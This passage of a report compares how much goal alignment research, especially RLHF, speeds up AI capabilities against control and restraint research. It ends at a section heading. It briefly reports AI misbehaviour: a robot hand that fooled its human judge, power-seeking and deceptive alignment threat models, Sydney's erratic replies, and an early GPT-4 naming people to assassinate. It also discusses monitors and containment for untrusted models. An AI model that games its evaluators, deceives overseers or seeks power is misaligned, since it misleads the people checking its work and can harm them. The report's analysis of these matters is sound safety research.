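# Capabilities spillover from goal alignment research compared with control and restraint research

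## Goals, capabilities and circumstances: what is compared and what spillover means

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Some of it also makes AI systems more capable or easier to sell, or makes companies willing to release them sooner. Researchers call this side effect capabilities spillover or capabilities externalities. Anyone who thinks fast AI progress is itself dangerous, because it leaves less time to solve safety problems, has to count spillover as a drawback. Researchers disagree about whether some kinds of safety research produce much more of it than others.

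Goal alignment research, the main suspected source of capabilities spillover, is work on making an AI system pursue the objectives its designers intend. Its best-known product is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that OpenAI and other companies used to turn programs that predict text into assistants that follow instructions. This report compares it with two alternatives, control research and restraint research. Control research is work on monitoring and containing an AI system, and on limiting its options, so that it does little harm even if its goals are wrong. Restraint research is work on limiting what AI systems can do, or how fast companies build more capable ones.

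### Three things a designer can change

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, examines the danger that people will build AI systems that plan well, understand their situation, and gain power over humans in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith uses the word "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives. Misaligned behaviour is competent behaviour aimed at the wrong thing, like that of an employee who steals from the firm. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned in this sense, because the fault lies in its ability rather than its objectives.

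The worry that AI systems might seek power rests on the argument that money, computing power and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner with a faulty objective has, by default, an incentive to get them. Carlsmith sorts designers' possible responses by whether they change the system's objectives, its capabilities or its circumstances.

Most technical alignment work focuses on objectives. Designers can write an objective by hand or shape one through training signals, including human feedback. Both methods usually rely on a proxy, something that correlates with the intended behaviour but isn't identical to it. In one experiment that Carlsmith cites, researchers used human feedback to train a system to grasp an object, but it learned to move its hand so that it only looked to the human judge as if it were grasping. Even with a perfect training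 signal, training selects for systems that perform well without determining why they do. For example, a system that learns to leave mazes whose exits are all marked with a green arrow may have learned to find green arrows rather than exits.

Another way to make an AI system safer is to limit its capabilities. A weaker system is easier to predict and correct, and is less likely to take or keep power. Designers could build narrow systems, such as one skilled at cancer research but useless at hacking, persuasion and military strategy. But Carlsmith thinks there are strong incentives to keep scaling up the most advanced systems, so a method that works only on weak ones may soon be obsolete.

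Circumstances consist of options and incentives. Options are what a system could do if it tried; a system on a computer without internet access can't do certain kinds of hacking. Incentives determine which of those options is worth choosing, given the system's objectives. Human society relies on both. Carlsmith's example is a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself and not for his client. This need not be a problem if the client pays him for the work, keeps him away from the company bank account, and relies on the law to make theft unattractive. But the arrangement depends on Bob's abilities. If he were a better hacker, he might be able to get into the account anyway. Goals, capabilities and circumstances therefore interact, and control over circumstances has to improve as capabilities do.

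### Full and practical alignment

Carlsmith also distinguishes full from practical alignment, which bears directly on the comparison. A system is *fully aligned* if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any input that the physical conditions of our universe allow, and *practically aligned* if it shows none on the inputs it will in fact receive. For example, a system that would steal if someone handed it a set of bank passwords is not fully aligned, but as far as this flaw goes, it is practically aligned if nobody ever does so.

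Practical alignment therefore requires designers to make the system behave well on some set of inputs, X, and requires them or others to keep its actual inputs within X. The larger X is, the less the restriction matters, and for a fully aligned system it does not matter at all. Carlsmith regards full alignment as very desirable, and thinks that a project to build a system that would seize power in some possible circumstances should at least raise a red flag. But he thinks practical alignment is what people ultimately care about.

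The three kinds of research are worth comparing because they are partial substitutes. If better goals and better monitoring can both bring a system to the same level of practical alignment, a difference in spillover is a reason to prefer one over the other. But they are not perfect substitutes. In a later essay, *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith considers limiting an AI's options most promising for systems that are not yet superintelligent, and thinks that anyone building a full superintelligence will probably also need a mature science of shaping its motivations.

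Goal alignment research works on objectives, control research works mainly on circumstances, and restraint research at the level of a single system works on capabilities. Carlsmith's later essay instead distinguishes motivations from options, which depend on both the system's capabilities and its environment. Under this distinction, control and system-level restraint both work on options. The environment includes oversight, like the guards in a prison, and static barriers, like the bars. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) likewise plan for two lines of defence against misalignment, starting with measures that act on the model itself.

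Part of restraint research concerns restraint on development, which means slowing or steering the whole process by which companies produce more capable models. This part has no place in the 2021 scheme because it does not concern the properties of any one system. Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* lists it as a separate factor, "capability restraint", beside progress in safety and the ability to evaluate risk. Carlsmith's *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* covers both a single company that slows down alone and many actors that slow down together.

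### How RLHF works

Much of the argument about spillover is about RLHF. RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the internet. Predicting a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used three steps to train OpenAI's model GPT-3 to follow instructions, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the training of ChatGPT as the same sequence.

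The sequence begins with supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on these examples, using about 13,000 prompts. At this stage the model learns to imitate the examples, without a reward signal.

Next come comparisons. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors saw between four and nine responses and ranked them from best to worst. Ranking is an economical way to collect data: four responses yield 6 pairs, and nine yield 36. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its loss function, the quantity that training pushes down, is

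$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the contractor preferred, y_l is the other response, and r_θ is the reward model's score, where θ represents the network's adjustable parameters. K is the number of responses in the ranking, and dividing by the number of pairs stops long rankings from dominating. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

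This formula is based on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which holds that the chance of one item beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. A gap of 0 means a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 1 means 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. A pair adds about 0.31 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores it 1 lower. Training on many thousands of such pairs makes the scores better match the contractors' choices. *InstructionCP* (2024) also names the Bradley-Terry model as the basis of direct preference optimisation, a later method that trains the language model on preferences without first learning a reward function.

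The reward model is a proxy in Carlsmith's sense, and a rough one. When Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into groups, the reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors outside them 69.6% of the time. The contractors themselves agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room for higher accuracy.

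The last step is reinforcement learning proper. The model receives a prompt, writes a response, and gets the reward model's score; an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The quantity to maximise is not the raw score but the score minus a penalty:

$$E\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

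The fraction compares how likely the model under training is to give response y with how likely the supervised model was to give it. The average of the fraction's logarithm over the model's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the model close to the supervised model. Without it, training could drift towards odd responses that the reward model scores highly but people would dislike.

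The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05 as its standard value, but lowered it to 0.0325 for runs with large reward models, on the grounds that better reward models are harder to over-optimise. If the new model is 5% more likely than the supervised model to produce each token of a 200-token response, the log ratio is 200 × ln 1.05, or about 9.8, and a β of 0.05 gives a penalty of about 0.49. The change is worthwhile only if the reward model scores the response at least 0.49 higher than the one it replaces, which corresponds to a predicted chance of about 62% that a human would prefer it.

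Ouyang and colleagues found that this procedure made GPT-3 worse on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called the loss an *alignment tax*, a term that now covers any performance, time or money given up to make a system aligned. They removed much of the loss, without lowering the contractors' ratings, by mixing in some training on the original text data.

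Supervised fine-tuning is older and simpler than RLHF, and it already moves a model some way towards following instructions. Only the comparisons, the reward model and the reinforcement learning distinguish RLHF from it, so a claim about what RLHF did for capabilities has to be about what those steps added beyond supervised fine-tuning.

### Three kinds of spillover

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" fairly narrowly, for cases where work meant to improve some measure of safety also raises general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. One example is learning from user preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns their preferences about summaries, answers and code may just become more intelligent. Work on truthfulness is another example, because truthfulness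 includes accuracy, which is a capability. The paper suggests that researchers who want a clearer gain in safety concentrate on honesty and on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

Even this narrow meaning is hard to apply to InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which looks like an enormous gain. On the benchmarks where the alignment tax appeared, the same method looks like a small loss. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that GPT-3 could already do some of the tasks, such as answering questions about code, but needed more careful prompting. So whether RLHF made the model more capable depends partly on whether "capable" means what a model can do with expert prompting or what it does when an ordinary user asks.

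A narrow definition also leaves out effects that occur through markets and decisions rather than the model's abilities. In the wide sense, capabilities spillover is any acceleration of AI capabilities or their deployment caused by safety research. It takes three forms. *Direct spillover* occurs when the safety technique itself makes models better at tasks or cheaper to build. *Commercial spillover* occurs when the technique makes products more attractive, which brings in revenue, investment and competitors. *Deployment spillover* occurs when the technique makes developers, customers or governments willing to train or release a system they would otherwise have held back.

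All three can arise from any of the three kinds of research. Carlsmith's later essay gives an example of direct spillover from restraint research. To choose which capabilities a model acquires, researchers want scaling laws, which predict a model's abilities from its size, data and computing power. Capabilities researchers want the same predictions, and anyone who has them can direct development more precisely. In the case of control research, a commenter on *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* argues that better control makes AI more economically useful and so speeds up the race between developers.

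| | Direct | Commercial | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal alignment research | Training on users' preferences yields a model that does their tasks better | An assistant that follows instructions wins customers, and rivals build their own | A developer releases a chatbot that it had held back for producing toxic text |
| Control research | A tool for finding sabotage in AI-written code also finds ordinary bugs, and developers train on the corrections | Reliable monitoring persuades businesses to hand valuable work to AI agents | A company runs a model whose goals it distrusts, because monitors are watching |
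| Restraint research | Scaling laws for dangerous abilities help developers to aim for useful ones | A model with no knowledge of how to make pathogens is easier to sell to cautious customers | A test that finds no dangerous ability clears a model for release |

Most of these entries describe possible mechanisms, so a filled cell does not mean a large effect. How strongly each mechanism operates is an empirical question.

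Commercial and deployment spillover often occur together, but deployment spillover can occur alone. If a laboratory uses monitoring to run a risky model on its own internal research, the model is used earlier than it would have been, but nothing reaches the market. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the objection that safety work leads to early release by creating a false perception of safety. A technique may also lead to early release because the system really is safer, and then the acceleration comes with a benefit.

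Spillover is a counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the safety researchers had done something else. If a product team would have invented the same method six months later, the spillover is six months of acceleration rather than the whole value of the method.

### Techniques that belong to more than one category

Many techniques fit in more than one of the three kinds of research. Removing a model's internet connection is plainly control, but interpretability, the study of the computation inside a model, is harder to classify. Researchers can use it for goal alignment, by checking whether training produced the objective they intended, or for control, by running a detector on a model's internal states while it works and halting the model when something looks wrong.

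Critique models, which point out flaws in another model's output, can likewise serve both goal alignment and control. During training, a critique can help a human judge tell a good answer from one that only looks good, and so improve the reward signal. After release, the same critique can help a human supervisor decide which outputs to block. Hendrycks and Mazeika classify anomaly detection, the automatic spotting of unusual inputs or behaviour, as a form of monitoring, and say it can trigger a fail-safe when a model meets an unfamiliar situation. They add that it can help show when a system is gaming a badly specified proxy. Such gaming is a fault in the system's goals. Capability tests can inform a decision to hold back a model or help a control team work out how strong its safeguards must be.

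Practitioners acknowledge that alignment and control research overlap. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, which argues for giving control more weight, says that many research directions ostensibly about alignment are highly relevant to control. Carlsmith finds that the tools for overseeing a system's behaviour are largely the same as those for evaluating it during training. The reason for thinking a given system safe separates the categories more cleanly. One can believe that the system would not cause a particular harm, that it could not do so without someone catching it in time, or that it lacks the ability. A single piece of research may support more than one of these beliefs.

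The spillover from a critique model depends on how it is used. Using it to train a commercial assistant can improve the product, which is direct spillover. When the same technique is used to monitor an untrusted internal system, its main effect may be to let the developer run that system at all. Counting the technique under either "alignment" or "control" therefore attributes to one field effects that depend on how the technique is used.

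Projects within each field also differ in how much they spill over. Goal alignment research includes RLHF, but also the work on honesty that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend because it need not raise accuracy. They also report that researchers can improve anomaly detection without substantial capabilities externalities, though this finding covers particular methods on one image-recognition benchmark, not monitoring in general. There can be a fairly definite answer to whether one project, used in a certain way by a certain developer, speeds up capabilities more than another. The answer for a whole field is an average over its projects, and it changes when researchers choose different ones.

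## The charge that goal alignment research sped up AI development

Critics who blame goal alignment research for speeding up AI mostly point to RLHF and its use in ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Several of these critics work on AI safety themselves. They complain that people who feared advanced AI developed the technique that made AI commercially successful.

### The argument in five premises

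The critics put the argument in different ways, but its strongest form has five premises:

1. Raw language models were hard to use. A network trained only to predict text had a lot of ability that ordinary users couldn't get at.
2. RLHF removed this obstacle. It made models better at doing what users asked, which is direct spillover. It also made them less likely to embarrass their developers, who became readier to release them, and that is deployment spillover.
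3. Usable products drew in money and rivals, and both brought forward more capable systems. This is commercial spillover.
4. Faster progress leaves less time to solve the problems that RLHF does not solve.
5. Losing that time is worse than whatever people gain from having the technology sooner.

The fourth premise matters because RLHF's effect on the pace of AI would be much less worrying if RLHF had solved the whole alignment problem. RLHF rewards what human judges approve of, and judges can approve of things that only look right, as they did with the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), but even he warns against loosely equating progress on RLHF with progress on alignment.

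### RLHF as the missing part of a product

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, makes the most specific accusation. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that RLHF helped remove a bottleneck that had kept language models from becoming a mass product. He had been telling colleagues so for about two years. He thinks developers would have struggled to get the same result by training models to imitate good dialogues, because RLHF lets them train for a wider range of behaviour and control it more finely. For example, they can stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considers the biggest problem with earlier attempts.

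Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft built into its search engine Bing in early 2023, which became notorious for unhinged replies. He believed that Microsoft had trained it on chat transcripts without RLHF, and he called it "economically unviable". If he was right about the training, Sydney shows roughly how commercially viable a chatbot was without RLHF. But he based this belief on another forum user's guess, and Sydney could also search the web, which gave hostile users a way to steer it that they didn't have with ChatGPT at the time.

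He worries about more than speed. He thinks ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimates that it affected AI investment by billions of dollars. He expects companies that large to be less careful than the smaller laboratories that had led the field, and thinks their commitment to AI makes regulation harder. So RLHF could have done harm even if it made dangerous systems arrive only a few weeks sooner.

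Christiano disputes how much difference RLHF made and thinks others would have built it anyway. But he concedes that the main argument for his group having done harm is broader than RLHF, and concerns safety-minded people helping to train language models at all.

### Alignment researchers as builders

In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, recounts how alignment goals motivated work that made models more capable. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, pushed to scale up the early GPT models. His argument was largely that alignment research needed a model strong enough for people to discuss human values with it. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the team struggled to make models obey instructions and then decided to make the models stronger. Some alignment researchers also joined WebGPT, a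 project to let a model browse the internet, on the grounds that being able to look things up would make it more honest. Ngo reports that a member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", and that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

Irving then moved to DeepMind, where few senior people took language models seriously. In 2020 he helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model, and he later led Sparrow, which was trained with RLHF and presented as alignment work. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. He later said that the raw networks were not very compelling to talk to, and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Coming from the head of a rival laboratory, this is good evidence for the first premise and fair evidence for the second, though Hassabis was not comparing RLHF with the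 next best method.

According to Ngo, the first paper from Anthropic's researchers described building a general-purpose assistant as a way of tackling alignment directly. They needed to build an assistant before they could study how to align it. Researchers who study the alignment of capable models need such models, and may build them themselves if nobody else has. The five premises leave this mechanism out. Restraint researchers who only write policy don't need capable models, but a control team does if it wants to test its monitors against a clever saboteur.

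Ngo's history draws on his own memory, conversations with colleagues and two journalists' books. It is more reliable about who built what than about why they built it. He often infers that safety arguments were rationalisations, which is hard for outsiders to check.

### Practical alignment in general

Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer on technology, considers practical alignment work in general, not just RLHF, to be extremely accelerationist. He thinks newspapers would still be treating AI as a minor subject if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that internet trolls taught to post abuse in 2016. He compares alignment techniques to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so the mechanism is part of what makes them worth having. In the same way, alignment makes AI attractive to customers and investors,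 a better platform for other companies to build on, and easier for governments to accept.

Nielsen therefore regards the usual split between "safety" and "capabilities" work as false. He thinks it misleads funders into supposing that moving a researcher from capabilities to safety must slow capabilities down. His version of the charge is harder to refute than Habryka's. Evidence that another technique would have worked as well as RLHF would undermine Habryka's claim but not Nielsen's, because that technique would also have been practical alignment work. To answer Nielsen, a defender would have to show that commercial teams would have produced such techniques about as soon without help from people worried about safety.

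Nielsen thinks alignment researchers face a dilemma, though he doesn't tell them to stop. Humanity may need this practical work to build safe systems at all, but it may also hasten a disaster while hardly improving the odds of avoiding one.

One of the people accused, a researcher named Sam who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI work that people can't easily check), accepts much of this charge. In the comments on *What just happened?*, he calls it "basically inevitable" that progress in alignment speeds up commercialisation. Many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment faults, so fixing them improves the product. He adds that companies still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, and objects that Ngo assumes the safety benefits are close to zero without examining them.

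The charge also extends to current research. Ngo argues that building AI systems to automate alignment research is very close to building ones to automate capabilities research, because the skills are so similar. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) lists automated alignment research among the strategies likely to repeat past mistakes.

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* agrees with this diagnosis but doesn't share the fear behind it. The essay describes much alignment work as "product development in disguise". Companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which are sensible aims for anyone selling a chatbot. The essay compares RLHF to the focus groups long used in product design, and argues that it teaches a chatbot to sound good without changing its underlying capabilities. This last point is hard to reconcile with direct spillover, but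 it is consistent with commercial spillover.

The essay's author also doubts the extinction story. In the author's view, AI could cause a catastrophe only if people handed important decisions and resources over to algorithms, and constant talk of AI's future power encourages them to do so. A reader persuaded by this would accept the first three premises but worry less about the lost time in the fourth. Such a reader would object that companies describe product work as protection against disaster, while harms in areas like criminal justice and health care get too little attention.

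### Do small early steps compound?

Conjecture, a London AI safety company, argues in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that even if RLHF came only slightly early, the effect might grow. Technical progress often follows an S-shaped curve whose early part looks exponential, so a small push near the beginning leads to a large difference later. The company also points out that if every alignment researcher excuses a small acceleration, the accelerations add up.

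Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For some years, only a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about the technique. Once it became public, laboratories trained their models to do it. Conjecture believes the delay slowed progress drastically but does not estimate by how much.

In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, objected that exponential growth doesn't have the consequence Conjecture wants. Let C be the level of capability and suppose that it grows at a constant rate k:

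$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC$$

If capability C grows exponentially at rate k, a discovery that multiplies C by 1.1 brings every later milestone forward by ln(1.1)/k. If capability doubles every year, k is ln 2 and milestones arrive about 50 days sooner. The gap in capability between a world with the discovery and one without it keeps widening, but the discovery brings a dangerous threshold forward by the same 50 days however long before the threshold it is made.

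Conjecture replied that an extra $2 billion of investment, growing by 20% a year, becomes far more after a decade. It would be about $12.4 billion, but if total investment grows at the same rate, the extra money remains the same fraction of the total, and the number of days gained stays the same.

Another commenter suggested that the argument might work if growth is faster than exponential. It does. Suppose that each gain also raises the growth rate, so that

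$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC^2$$

Capability then reaches any very high threshold after roughly 1/(kC) years, and a 10% boost removes about 9% of the time remaining. That is nearly 22 months if 20 years remain and about five and a half months if five years remain, so early steps would matter more. AI systems that help to develop their successors are a reason to think progress could take this form. Conjecture may therefore be right, but its conclusion needs a stronger assumption than the exponential curve it drew.

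### How safer systems can increase danger

In the premises so far, the harm is lost time. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), written to advise governments and foundations on which alignment work to fund, describes a wider set of ways alignment work might backfire.

The charge against RLHF is closest to what Guest and colleagues call the *relative progress problem*. Society wants safeguards to advance faster than dangerous capabilities, so alignment work does harm if it advances those capabilities more. It can advance them by making systems more useful, which brings in revenue for the next training run and helps engineers do AI research. Interpretability sometimes yields design ideas, and one group that made models handle longer inputs said such work had inspired its method. Capabilities researchers may also describe their projects as alignment to get funding.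 Warnings about powerful AI can make people want to build it, as happened to varying degrees with the founders of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Guest and colleagues suspect that accidental design insights matter little, since so many people already look for them on purpose.

A *false sense of security* arises when alignment work makes a system, or AI in general, look safer than it is. A developer may release a model whose good behaviour is superficial. Or a technique may work well on present systems, persuading governments that they needn't prepare, and then fail on later ones. Guest and colleagues also use Sydney as an example, but draw the opposite lesson from Habryka. Microsoft could probably have used RLHF to hide the chatbot's worst behaviour. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have been better off because it didn't, since the public learned about misalignment from a system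 too weak to do much damage.

The *dangerous valley* can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. A developer receives much of the profit from releasing a system but bears only part of the losses from a catastrophe. So at intermediate levels of safety, release is good for the developer and bad for everyone else. To take invented numbers, suppose a company would earn $10 billion from release and could lose at most $100 billion, everything it owns, in a catastrophe. On average it profits from release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Society would gain $50 billion and could lose $10 trillion, so it benefits on average only if the chance is below 0.5%.

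At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the company doesn't release the system and nobody is hurt. If alignment research lowers the chance to 5%, the company releases it, and society's expected result falls from zero to a loss of $450 billion, even though the system is four times safer. Further research that lowered the chance to 0.4% would turn the loss into an expected gain of $10 billion. In this example, safety research does harm when it reduces the risk enough for the company to release the system but not enough for society to benefit. A regulator with the power to block release could prevent such losses altogether. The same reasoning applies earlier, when a company decides whether to train a system that might be dangerous even before release.

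This is the most general argument that safety research makes the deployment of dangerous systems more likely, and it isn't specific to goal alignment. The calculation doesn't depend on why the risk fell, so monitoring that lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% affects the company's decision to deploy in the same way as goal alignment research that achieves the same reduction.

Guest and colleagues also describe a *bad principal problem*, which concerns misuse rather than speed. They argue that a system that faithfully serves a malicious owner is worse than one that doesn't. Alignment with users can cause a similar problem. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, it used RLHF to make an early version as helpful as possible. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI, this version suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

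Guest and colleagues still expect that funders can mitigate these problems well enough to make alignment work highly beneficial. They advise public funders to prefer projects that reduce large risks more than they increase usefulness, partly because companies will pay for usefulness anyway.

### Facts and values in the charge

The first four premises are empirical. Few people dispute the first, that raw models were awkward to use. Habryka and Christiano disagree mainly about the second. For the third, Guest and colleagues cite reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, declared a "code red" after the release of ChatGPT. This shows that a rival reacted to ChatGPT, but not how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. The fourth depends on the shape of the growth curve and on how valuable early research time is. Alignment research may be easier later, when researchers have more capable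 systems to study and to help them. If so, losing a year now matters less than it seems.

The fifth premise is a value judgement. Conjecture holds that if unaligned AI has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, speeding up public progress towards it is "obviously bad". People who agree on every probability could still disagree about this, because they may differ in how they weigh a lower chance of catastrophe against the benefits of having AI sooner, which might include help with other threats to humanity.

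Conjecture's demand for a high burden of proof partly depends on the same judgement. The company compares advancing capabilities to theft, which most people think needs an overwhelming justification, but the comparison works only for those who already think acceleration is wrong. Conjecture also argues, without relying on this premise, that people should distrust reasons for advancing capabilities, including their own, because they can gain money and prestige by finding them. In the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Shah replied that this doesn't match his experience of alignment teams, where social pressure favours safety work and people have put more effort into arguing for caution.

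Ngo accepts most of the history, but he is not confident that faster AI progress has been bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to reason reliably about effects on that scale. He objects that researchers who set out to make safety advance faster than capabilities did so much to advance capabilities. He concludes that people who tend to bring about the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with great power, even if the results turn out well.

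## The reply that usable alignment is itself a safety gain

In his 2023 defence of his work on RLHF, Christiano argues that the work sped AI up very little, perhaps by a few days. He also argues that getting AI systems to do what people want has some safety value, which critics leave out if they count only the acceleration. This second argument could hold even if the work sped AI up more than he claims.

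### Building the simple version first

Christiano started from the view that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to produce actions they rate highly. He never expected the simple version to be enough, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could do serious harm, perhaps too suddenly for anyone to correct. He wanted to work on solving these problems. But before 2017, he recalls, most machine learning researchers thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He worked on RLHF partly to overcome the mundane objections.

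He thinks it's hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before somebody has implemented the basic solution. A researcher who warns that RLHF won't prevent some speculative failure will persuade few people if nobody has built RLHF or seen the failure. Building RLHF also shows which worries are real. He thinks much of the earlier alignment work was necessary only if RLHF needed an impossible number of human judgements, and InstructGPT showed that it doesn't.

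RLHF also provides components for more ambitious proposals. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. In recursive reward modelling, people use AI assistants to help them judge the work of the next system. Like RLHF, both methods learn a reward from an overseer whose time is expensive. Christiano thinks both could plausibly align systems somewhat more capable than humans.

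These proposals have been slow to enter use. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, knew of no highly capable general system that used debate. They also checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which the techniques might fail. On their tentative analysis, five of these conditions threaten RLHF, and four of those also threaten debate. For example, both techniques depend on judging an answer being easier than producing it. They do not count the fifth condition, deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its trainers' aims, as a threat to debate, because one debater might expose the other. So debate would add something important, but techniques built from the same parts inherit many of the same weaknesses.

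Christiano's argument about engineering skill holds even if debate fails. If alignment researchers avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful, few of them would know how to implement a better proposal when one came along. He contrasts himself with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk, who often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano says that some of those plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the human raters, and that people can implement complex things by taking small steps.

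He also thinks the strategy implied by the charge, delaying AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, is "holistically unwise". He compares it to lobbying against improvements to the tax code to keep taxes painful so that the public opposes new ones. This might suit someone who just wants lower taxes, but it's counterproductive for someone who wants taxes to do less damage.

Conjecture thinks the main danger is that AI capabilities are advancing too fast. On that view, frustrating products are useful, just as painful taxes are useful to someone who wants to cut taxes. But leaving AI badly behaved is an odd response if the main danger is AI that does things nobody wants. Christiano adds that RLHF doesn't seem to increase the abilities most relevant to catastrophe, and that it affects the pace of progress only indirectly, by making systems more useful.

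Another objection, close to the lesson Guest and colleagues drew from Sydney, is that RLHF hides problems that would otherwise push developers to find a more fundamental solution. Christiano doubts this. He expects that developers would try many other hacks first, or adopt RLHF a bit later. Researchers can still study these problems by training models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak human supervision whose mistakes a better supervisor can catch.

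Because Christiano doesn't equate progress on RLHF with progress on alignment, he wants a specific argument that each project addresses an important failure. Projects he would support include training against failures too rare or too harmful to learn from in use, getting correct answers in fields where human judges can't easily tell what is correct, and producing small, contained examples of failures that might eventually kill people. He doesn't list making a commercial assistant more pleasant, so his defence leaves out much of what companies have done with RLHF. He also accepts that if learning from human evaluations can't work at all for advanced AI, most of the benefits he claims aren't real.

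### The overhang argument

Conjecture singled out Christiano's argument about overhang, which is capability that people could get quickly from existing models, chips or money but haven't yet used, for criticism. Christiano argues that without RLHF, people would have kept underestimating language models, and that progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

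He applies the same reasoning to money. He would much prefer a world where training transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society completely) costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion. If spending on the largest training run doubles every year, it takes more than three years to rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. But an industry that could afford $10 billion and had held itself to $1 billion could make the same jump as fast as it could buy the chips.

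Christiano also believes that most effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems much closer to the dangerous level, because only those will show interesting forms of deception. If so, slowing progress by a year at that stage would help safety more than doing so now. He claims only that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

Conjecture replies that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities, since both let AI systems do more, sooner. It adds that nobody has a theory of which capabilities are safe in which models. A technique that is harmless in GPT-3 may not be harmless in GPT-4, and if developers learn of it early, they will build it into later models from the start. The company compares each advance to rolling a die that is weighted more heavily against humanity each time.

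One commenter on Conjecture's post pointed out that the first part of this doesn't rebut Christiano's claim, which is that discovering capabilities now uses up an overhang that would otherwise cause a jump later. Another commenter asked when closing an overhang would clearly be good, and imagined a button that makes half of the remaining capabilities research happen at once, then halts research until the world would have caught up anyway. If dangerous AI is ten years away, it still arrives in year ten after the button is pressed, but safety researchers get year five's models today and have five years to study them.

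The commenter lists several ways real cases differ from the button. The overhang might never have closed on its own. Impressive demonstrations might attract investment, or longer experience with better models might produce new ideas. In the worst case, the overhang is the only thing delaying dangerous AI, and closing it is a disaster. The release of ChatGPT is a poor match for the button, because rivals reacted and no halt followed. Christiano can reply that people would soon have noticed what language models could do anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. That reduces the harm of closing the overhang, but also the benefit, since an overhang that was about to close had little time to grow.

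### Useful enough to release

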